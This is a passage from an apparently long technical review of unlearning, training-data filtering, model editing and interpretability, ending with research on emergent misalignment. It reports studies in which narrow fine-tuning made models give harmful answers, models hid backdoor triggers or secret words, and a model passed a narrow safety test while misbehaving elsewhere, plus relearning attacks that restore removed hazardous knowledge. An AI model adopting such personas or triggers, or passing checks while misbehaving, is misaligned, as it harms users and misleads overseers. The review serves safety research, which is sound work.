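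*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible the forgotten facts still were before an attack. This accessibility predicted how much each model would recover, but not which facts would return. A possible explanation is that unlearning blocks a route the model uses to retrieve many facts, and that retraining on a few of them reopens the route for all of them.

### The case that some methods remove more

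*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods create an "illusion of forgetting" by suppressing outputs while the knowledge remains in the hidden representations. Several newer methods give reason to doubt that this is true of every method.

The most relevant method is MCU, from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which uses Deeb and Roger's test on pretrained knowledge. The paper argues that ordinary unlearning separates unwanted from wanted texts mainly along the directions in which a model's activations vary most, and that relearning easily reverses this separation. MCU also separates the texts along directions in which activations vary less, and relearning leaves those changes largely intact. On the computer security questions in WMDP, accuracy after the relearning attack was markedly lower with MCU than with other methods.

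Another method, in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), kept accuracy on the unlearned questions below 40% after five passes of relearning, while most alternatives returned to about 50%. Guessing would give 35%. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage to four existing methods, which reduces recovery for all of them, even when the attacker can change every weight. Those results are for TOFU, a collection of invented biographies that models learn by fine-tuning, so they may overstate the benefit. The paper also reports that adding the stage to RMU reduces recovery on WMDP.

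*Erase or Hide?* also reports better resistance on TOFU and on another collection, FaithUn. It tested the models' inner layers on a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. After gradient difference, accuracy was about 20%, so the layers still carried the information in reversed form. After the paper's own method, accuracy was about 50%, as expected if the information is gone or no longer readable in those layers.

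These results show that unlearning can be much harder to reverse than it was in 2024. They are weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because each paper chose the attacks against its own method. Deeb and Roger found that RepNoise, an earlier defence designed to resist fine-tuning, failed when they tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths. There is good evidence that the older methods mostly hide facts learned in pretraining, but it is still unclear whether the newest ones do too. Most of these tests also used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

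### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data can prevent a model from learning unwanted knowledge, so that none remains hidden in it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing documents related to biological threats. They first flagged every document that contained at least two suspicious terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the total. A developer can then discard all the flagged documents or use a small classifier to decide which ones to keep. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

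Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities. The filtered models also resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, but had no effect on the filtered models.

Filtering adds little compute only if the developer does it before training, since applying it to a finished model means training again from scratch. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered threat-related questions well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage together.

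Removing whole documents from training data discards the harmless text in them and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. One version lets the model read medical tokens but not learn to predict them. A stricter one replaces them with a marker. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with the stricter filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

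Filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology, which is close to medicine, but not of other subjects. Matching an unfiltered model's medical ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning text for the strictly filtered model as for a model unlearned with RMU. The filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, probably because a model can easily learn to distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones.

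### Reserving weights for unwanted knowledge

Filters miss some dangerous documents, and the model learns something from each one. Gradient routing addresses this by confining unwanted knowledge to chosen weights, which the developer deletes after training. In the two-neuron network y = 3 relu(x) − relu(2x + 1), suppose the second neuron, B, is reserved for unwanted data. Unwanted examples then update only B. Wanted examples run with B switched off, so the first neuron, A, learns to work without it. Deleting B leaves y = 3 relu(x).

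In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) call their version selective gradient masking (SGTM). Examples with uncertain labels update all the weights, but the unwanted ones mostly change the reserved weights, which already handle that kind of text. One test aimed to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, so a filter would have let it all through. With SGTM, the remaining weights learned only as much Spanish from this text as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the amount.

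They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They then measured how much fine-tuning the model needed to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
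| Filtering out biology and related fields | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM matched the stricter filter while keeping more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. But the model was slightly weaker, as if it had been trained with 5% to 6% less computation. This weakness may partly explain its resistance to relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned at similar rates in the later stages.

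*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a method that puts each sensitive subject in its own small module so that a company can switch subjects on for trusted users. The modules are made of extra neurons added to every MLP block. During training, text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. In a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, switching off a module removed nearly as much ability in its subject as filtering that subject out of the training data. Performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

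One GRAM training run produced all five versions compared, using a fifth of the compute of five filtered runs. Its four modules can be kept or removed in 16 combinations. When half of the data had no labels, GRAM removed more knowledge than filtering did, because the unlabelled text could still train the right module. Anyone who publishes the weights would have to delete the unwanted modules rather than just switch them off.

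The relearning test for GRAM used only about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. With that amount of data, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while a model that had undergone unlearning after training regained almost all of the removed knowledge. The gap between GRAM and an ordinary model on removed subjects widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at those subjects in absolute terms. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in its Claude models and warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

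Similar training can target behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trains two adapters with reinforcement learning. When a detector flags unintended behaviour, only one adapter learns from that example, and its gradients are doubled to make up for the other's missing updates.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, can start from a finished model, whereas filtering and gradient routing have to start before the model learns the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method to a trained model, then trained a new model from random weights to imitate it. The new model acquired the wanted abilities but little of the knowledge that unlearning had hidden. It relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the first model, and in some cases almost as slowly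 as a model trained on filtered data.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly and repairing it by distillation. This method, UNDO, sets the starting weights to

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a little noise. A larger α gives more resistance but requires more repair. At its strongest setting on small models, UNDO resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

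Results were less favourable for Gemma 2 2B. UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods struck a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to insufficient repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original training used. The quality of the teacher also matters. In *DUET* (2026), a student that imitated a model damaged by gradient ascent had poor general knowledge and had not properly forgotten the target. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones to save running costs, so a careful unlearning step beforehand would add little expense for them.

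## What edits reveal about how a network works

Researchers also edit networks to find out how they work. A neuron that is active whenever a model recalls a fact might cause the recall or merely accompany it. If changing the neuron changes the answer as predicted, that is evidence that the neuron helps cause the recall. Meng and colleagues likewise took the success of their editing method, ROME, as support for their view that middle MLP layers store facts.

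A successful edit directly shows that a neuron can control the output, but not that it did so before the edit. For example, the network y = 3 relu(x) − relu(2x + 1) outputs 0 at x = 1. To make it output 1, one can raise the first neuron's outgoing weight from 3 to 4 or change the second's from −1 to −2/3. If the network also had a third neuron with an incoming weight of 1, no bias and an outgoing weight of 0, raising that outgoing weight to 1 would work just as well, even though the neuron contributed nothing to the original output.

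### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit with an experiment called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the program saves all its internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
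3. In the restored run, the noise remains, but the program puts back the clean activations at one token and one layer.

The tracing effect is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. In one example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one vector raised it to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the drop.

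Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, peaking at layer 15. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6.

### Does tracing predict where to edit?

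If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers, one at a time, and measured how much each edit raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. They compared this score with the tracing effect for the same fact and layer.

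At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but the edits still worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

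These percentages make the result look a little stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and the 94.7% probably reflects mostly the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the task imitated tracing by training the model to give the right answer despite the noise.

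As Hase and colleagues argue, tracing may still show where information travels during a run, which is a different question from where a change would be most effective. Tracing also singled out the last token of the subject's name, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact, in which case the exact layer should hardly matter.

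Later work mostly supports the negative result. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that confirmed it on more models, and proposes using gradients to choose the layer instead. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a single fact, the location of the Eiffel Tower, to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced formulas and verbal descriptions of rules to layers 2–4 of GPT-J, and specific instances of the rules to layers 13–15.

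*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the main apparent exception, in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing effects and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working at layers where the tracing effect had faded. Both correlations are between averages for groups of layers, so even the higher one does not show that tracing finds the best layer for a particular fact.

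Another reply is that causal tracing is the wrong way to locate facts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that later extract it for the answer. Edits guided by causal tracing changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights, so the paper's method targets the lookup components. Causal tracing is still used, for instance in *Moir* (2026) to choose which layers to edit in six models.

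### Why one behaviour has many handles

An edit can succeed at a layer that played no part in the original answer, partly because every block adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose the right answer gets 5 points from each of two layers, and its closest rival has 4 points in total. Removing either layer's contribution leaves the right answer ahead by 5 to 4, so neither layer is necessary on its own, although removing both changes the answer. To make the rival win, an editor must add more than 6 points to it, and can do so at any layer able to write in the rival's direction, even one that contributed nothing before. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

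Later layers can also compensate for a missing part. Suppose an early block adds 5 points to the right answer, and a later neuron adds relu(5 − s), where s is the answer's score so far. Normally the neuron adds nothing. If an experimenter deletes the early block, s falls to 0 and the neuron adds the missing 5 points. The output stays the same, so the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the early block contributed nothing. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) cites work by McGrath and colleagues as evidence that real networks sometimes have several mechanisms for one task.

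Features can also share neurons. Two neurons can represent three features as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Deleting the first neuron erases the first feature and distorts the other two. Someone who tested only the first feature would conclude that the neuron represents only that feature. The second feature depends on both neurons, so editing either one changes it.

Such sharing seems to affect unlearning in practice. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the three unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. With every method, models with more separate features lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep.

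### Reading the trace of fine-tuning

Researchers can also try to work out what a finished change did. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that finetuning had each given a narrow peculiarity. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one expressed a preference for cats.

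The method needs no fine-tuning data. The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts, and averaged the difference between their residual streams at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words and also used them as steering vectors. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the words included "culinary", and steering produced a cake recipe in response to a request for a joke.

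As a test of how informative the results were, GPT-5 used them to describe what each model had learned. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, where a 2 roughly means that the general subject is right.

| What GPT-5 could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
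| Ordinary answers, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards cakes on all inputs. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the original model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two, as expected if the trace is a bias that helps only on the training subject.

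Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 no longer reached an average grade above 2 in any setting. The models also absorbed the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The method therefore works best on the artificial models that researchers build to study unwanted behaviour, and success on them is weak evidence of how well it would work on an ordinary commercial model. The trace reveals the subject of the training but not how the new behaviour works.

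*Circuit-Diff* (2026) takes a more controlled approach, using an edit to a single fact to look for knowledge in an attribution graph, a map of how a network's internal features influence each other. The simplified model behind the graph became much less accurate as edits accumulated, so each test model has only one edit. A difference in the graph after the edit shows where the change takes effect, which may not be where the old fact was stored.

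### Training a model to describe its own changes

Instead of interpreting activations, one can train a model to report what fine-tuning did to it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first fine-tune many copies of a model, each with a known peculiarity, and store each change as a LoRA adapter. They then train one further adapter to minimise

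L = average over i of −log P(yᵢ | q; model + change i + describer)

where q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", yᵢ is the right answer for change i, and the describer is the adapter in training. For a new fine-tuned model, the user adds the describer and asks the same question.

In the first test, each change made the model refer to some topic, such as basketball, but only when a prompt began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the describer on 4,660 such changes and tested it on 100 others. In a second test, each model had learned a hundred invented news stories about one event, and the describer had to produce a headline that the model had never seen. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. These are the averages for Qwen3 4B:

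| Describer | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| None, question only | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |

The describer found hidden topics about as well as a method that asked 20 questions that included the secret code. It still scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. But a describer trained for one task was almost useless for the other.

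Goel and colleagues trained describers to report the three-digit code that triggers the hidden behaviour, but the describers got none of 100 right in any of five models. The researchers suggest that a describer can name the topic just by setting off the behaviour, but must work backwards through the circuit that recognises the trigger to find the code. If so, a correct description is no evidence that the describer follows the circuit. The researchers leave open whether describers work mainly from the weights or from the activations those weights produce.

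### Splitting weights into parts

Parameter decomposition addresses the mechanism more directly, by splitting a network's weights into parts that each do one job. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to activations along its vector v and produces output along its vector u. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so features that share neurons can have separate parts.

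A weight matrix can be split into a sum of parts in infinitely many ways. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) narrows the choice with four requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights, each part must be simple, the model should need only a few of them for any input, and removing any combination of the unneeded parts must leave the output unchanged. The last requirement is stricter than requiring the output to stay the same only when all the unneeded parts are removed together. If one part adds 2 to an output and another subtracts 2, removing both changes nothing, but removing just one changes the output, so both count as needed.

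VPD trains a helper network to estimate how much each part of a model matters for each token. VPD then weakens the supposedly unneeded parts, both at random and in the combinations that do the most harm, and trains the parts and the helper to keep the output stable. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 parts remained in use, and each token needed an average of 205.

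The split between needed and "unneeded" parts is imperfect. With only the parts of nonzero estimated importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. An automated search for harmful combinations also found sets of "unneeded" parts whose removal completely changed the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested an edit on a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, by replacing its u with the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects. One trained on 10 examples did less damage in nearby text but more in text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues call their example cherry-picked because the model happened to have a few parts devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

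Vigouroux and Sharkey save computation by splitting only the weights the model uses for chosen inputs and leaving the rest in one large remainder. In a 12-layer model, they split the weights behind two completions common in Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". This gave 248 parts, some of which were specific to one completion. Removing those parts erased that completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged.

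They then swapped the u vectors between matching parts for the two completions, with some rescaling. The model now completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while most other predictions barely changed. The swap is better evidence than the removal because the training had not optimised for it. They tried only two pairs of parts, chosen in advance. Both were for short memorised phrases, which are probably easier to isolate than knowledge about the world.

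Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, scale the idea to single matrices in models as large as Qwen3 8B. Their method, ASPD, ties each part to a feature of the model's activations and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output, not the whole model's. To test editing, they removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature and divided the change in that feature by the change in all others. On Qwen3 8B, this ratio was 6.7 times as high as for randomly chosen parts when they targeted one feature, and 11.1 times as high when they targeted several. For VPD's parts, the ratio was slightly lower than for random ones.

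For a single feature, the ratio of intended change to change elsewhere was only 0.053, so the measured change elsewhere was still about 19 times as large as the intended one. ASPD also drops the VPD losses that train parts to be independently removable, so there is less reason to treat its parts as separate mechanisms, although they are more useful for edits in large models.

### Sufficiency, necessity, location and understanding

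A successful edit is good evidence that changing those weights is enough to change the behaviour on the inputs tested. Finding out whether a group of parts is enough to produce the behaviour requires a separate test, in which those parts run alone. Vigouroux and Sharkey did this with 1,638 parts that a small model uses for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The parts alone predicted CSS much as the full model did, but failed on other languages.

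To test whether part of a network is necessary for a behaviour, an experimenter has to remove that part. If the behaviour disappears while others remain, the part was necessary under the conditions tested. If every behaviour deteriorates, the removal may have broken the model as a whole. If nothing changes, other parts may be duplicating the removed part's role or compensating for its loss, so the experimenter also has to remove likely substitutes.

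A claim that an edit has found where a behavior is located needs a comparison with edits at other places. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found that the best possible edits at random locations were sometimes as effective as training the whole model. The several unrelated fixes for Qwen's loops also suggest that a successful fix doesn't establish location. Comparing two locating methods doesn't settle the question, because both may be wrong. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing which weights will store certain knowledge before the model trains on it, so the correct location is known.

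The strongest claim is to understand how the network works, and the best evidence for it is a correct prediction about an edit that was not used to find the mechanism, such as the numpy swap. A successful edit alone is weak evidence because, as Ahmed notes about language models that edit weights, a search can find a good edit without any understanding. Understanding also does not guarantee the best edit. In the emoticon test, the adapter trained on 947 examples worked better than the edit based on a known mechanism, although training the adapter did not require knowing how the model completes emoticons.

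## Side effects of narrow changes and what they mean for control

An edit can work without anyone knowing how, and it can also change behaviour nobody thought to test. Fine-tuning on a narrow task is the best-studied example.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, researchers found that training a language model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers on other subjects (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. On new coding requests, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

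Betley and colleagues also asked the trained model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. Some praised Nazi ideology or recommended hiring a hitman. The original model gave no misaligned answers, while GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave them about half the time after the same training. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

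Betley and colleagues compared the result with three controls: a model trained on secure code, a model trained to comply with harmful requests, and a model trained on the same insecure code but with requests that asked for it, for example to teach a class. None became misaligned in a similar way. They therefore suggest that the intent implied by the replies matters more than the code. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1, trained as in the third control, gave 7.1% misaligned answers when the test questions also mentioned a class.

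The rates depend heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that GPT-4o's rate was 20% on the eight selected questions but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Low rates are also hard to interpret, because training data that merely expressed odd preferences produced rates of 5.88% and 4.52% in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026).

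### A shared direction for bad characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a learned collection, here of 2.1 million. They took the 1,000 directions that fine-tuning on bad advice had strengthened most and tried each as a steering vector. The direction with the most control over misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment.

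One proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining. Strengthening a bad character lowers the training loss by making bad advice more likely, but it also makes the character's other behaviors more likely.

A simplified calculation shows how training a model to misbehave on one topic can make it misbehave on others. Let the model's tendency to misbehave on a topic be s + t, where s is shared by all topics and t is specific to that topic, and let both start at 0. If training on coding raises the total for coding to 2, gradient descent raises both parts equally, to s = 1 and t = 1. The total for medicine is then 1 because s is shared, although the training data contained no medicine.

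Later work found similar directions in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) induced misalignment rates of up to 62% in open models by steering with single features, which they traced to web texts about villains and domination. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) removed such a direction from a misaligned Qwen model and cut its misalignment rate from 21% to 10%, so the direction was a cause but probably not the only one. The rate also depended on the training method. Training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 3.4% with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning.

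### Results on newer open models

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets each and tested them for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after it. A rise from 20% to 40% gives Δ = 0.25. The table shows averages for six of the models.

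| Model | Average Δ | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Fine-tuning on good replies to the same prompts caused almost no shift. Ministral's high figure may partly reflect lost ability. The two newest models shifted least, which is encouraging, but the training may have had less effect on Qwen3.8 because LoRA changed the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each combination also had only one training run.

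Better pretraining data did not solve the problem either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) produced models that behaved better before fine-tuning, but all of them became misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a way to compute one automatically. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation for an "evil" trait. It subtracts averages in the same way as the calculation that gave the direction for Qwen's loops, but uses the model's answers under an evil system prompt and a helpful one.

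Developers can use such a vector to predict, reverse or prevent a change in character.

To predict side effects, they measure how far training moves the model along the vector. Wang and colleagues did this with their toxic persona direction. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. This is a useful early warning, but the team already knew which direction to watch.

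To reverse a change, developers steer the finished model away from the trait. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) instead steered a misaligned Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty, which lowered its misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. A little more training can work better than steering. Wang and colleagues repaired GPT-4o in 35 training steps of four examples each. Training on secure code left 0.1% of answers misaligned, and training on correct health advice left 0.5%. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that quick repair in its own tests came largely from a difference in reply length.

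Prevention works the other way round: developers add the evil vector during training and remove it afterwards,

h′ = h + αe

where e is the vector and α sets the strength. In the simplified calculation, suppose the vector supplies 1.6 of the 2 that training demands for coding. The weights then have to supply only 0.4, so s and t both end at 0.2. Without the vector, the total for medicine is 0.2 instead of 1.

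The total for coding is also only 0.4, so the model has learned less of the narrow task. Kaczér and colleagues observed this problem with preventive steering, which worked very well against broad misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning but weakened the narrow behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it could stop the model from learning the task at all. They got the best overall results by mixing in ordinary examples that misaligned models predict much worse than aligned models do.

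Subtracting the vector during training can backfire. If the subtraction removes 1, the weights have to supply 3, and s rises to 1.5. Drake and Eberstadt saw this kind of effect with bad medical advice and full fine-tuning. Steering away from the persona raised misalignment from about 19% to 28% in a 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7B model.

### Removing a concept's direction during fine-tuning

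Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes the activations' component along an unwanted direction throughout training. After training, the model runs without the deletion. In the simplified calculation, s has no effect on the output during training and gets no gradient, so t rises to 2 and the total for medicine stays at 0. According to Drake and Eberstadt, CAFT reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral Small 24B.

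Nadaf tested a similar method on a 14B Qwen model, deleting a small group of directions found before any fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when random directions were deleted. But the narrow behaviour also fell, from 90% to 0%. The two measures overlap because both use the same rating of how aligned an answer is, so the method may be more selective than it appears. But if giving reckless advice is part of the bad character, no method can remove that character and fully keep the reckless advice.

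Timing also mattered. Deleting the directions from an already misaligned model as it ran removed only 36% of the misalignment, and editing the weights after training failed in all three forms tested. All three converted the directions into weight changes in much the same way, so a different kind of edit might succeed.

### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train a model with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the prompt out when the model is in use. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. After training with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model used capitals but still answered in English when the prompt was left out. The prompt already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its default language. In the simplified calculation,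 the prompt plays the same role as the added persona vector.

For insecure code, training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" removed most of the broad misalignment, and the models still wrote insecure code when the prompt was absent. In Drake and Eberstadt's test, inoculation cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 0.0%. The method needs no extra data and no access to the model's activations, but it is less reliable in other settings. Kaczér and colleagues found that it worked less well on a 7B model than on a 32B one and weakened the narrow behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted trait, possibly because the original model refused, and a prompt that doesn't bring out a trait can account for little of that trait in the training data.

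The main objection to inoculation is that it can tie the trait to a prompt instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. When they asked the model its name in the format of those answers, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers. But when the inoculation prompt was present, the rate was close to 100%, and a prompt that asked for the opposite also brought the persona back in many cases.

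Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models, probably on replies that the model itself wrote. In a separate test on GPT-4.1, the inoculation prompt triggered misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on the model's own replies, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's replies.

### Passing a narrow test and failing a broad one

Diluting bad training data is a common way to limit its harm. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned, so a developer who used only that test would have approved it.

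The rate rose to 22.3% when they asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. The good examples had taught the model to behave well in ordinary conversation, but not in contexts that resembled the bad examples. Training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code worked much better, leaving a rate of 0.41% with the coding prompt, though that was still about ten times the rate without it.

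A test can also miss a change because it measures a different behaviour. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight questions, but their average shift towards discrimination was 0.18.

### What a developer may claim

Tests can support a claim such as "on these prompts, with these settings, the edited model gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time", but they do not guarantee how the model will behave on other prompts. Suppose eight questions are a random sample of everything users might ask, and none of them produces a bad answer. At 95% confidence, up to 31% of the questions users might ask could still produce one, since 0.69⁸ is about 0.05. Collecting a thousand answers to each of the eight questions would not lower that 31%.

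Some edits come with mathematical guarantees. Adding an input with zero weights cannot change a network's output, and a rank-one update cannot change a layer's output for any input perpendicular to the update's row vector. But these guarantees concern calculations, and nobody knows how to state "does not deceive users" as a condition on a large model's weights, so nobody can prove it the same way.

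A sound claim about an edited model therefore needs several kinds of test:

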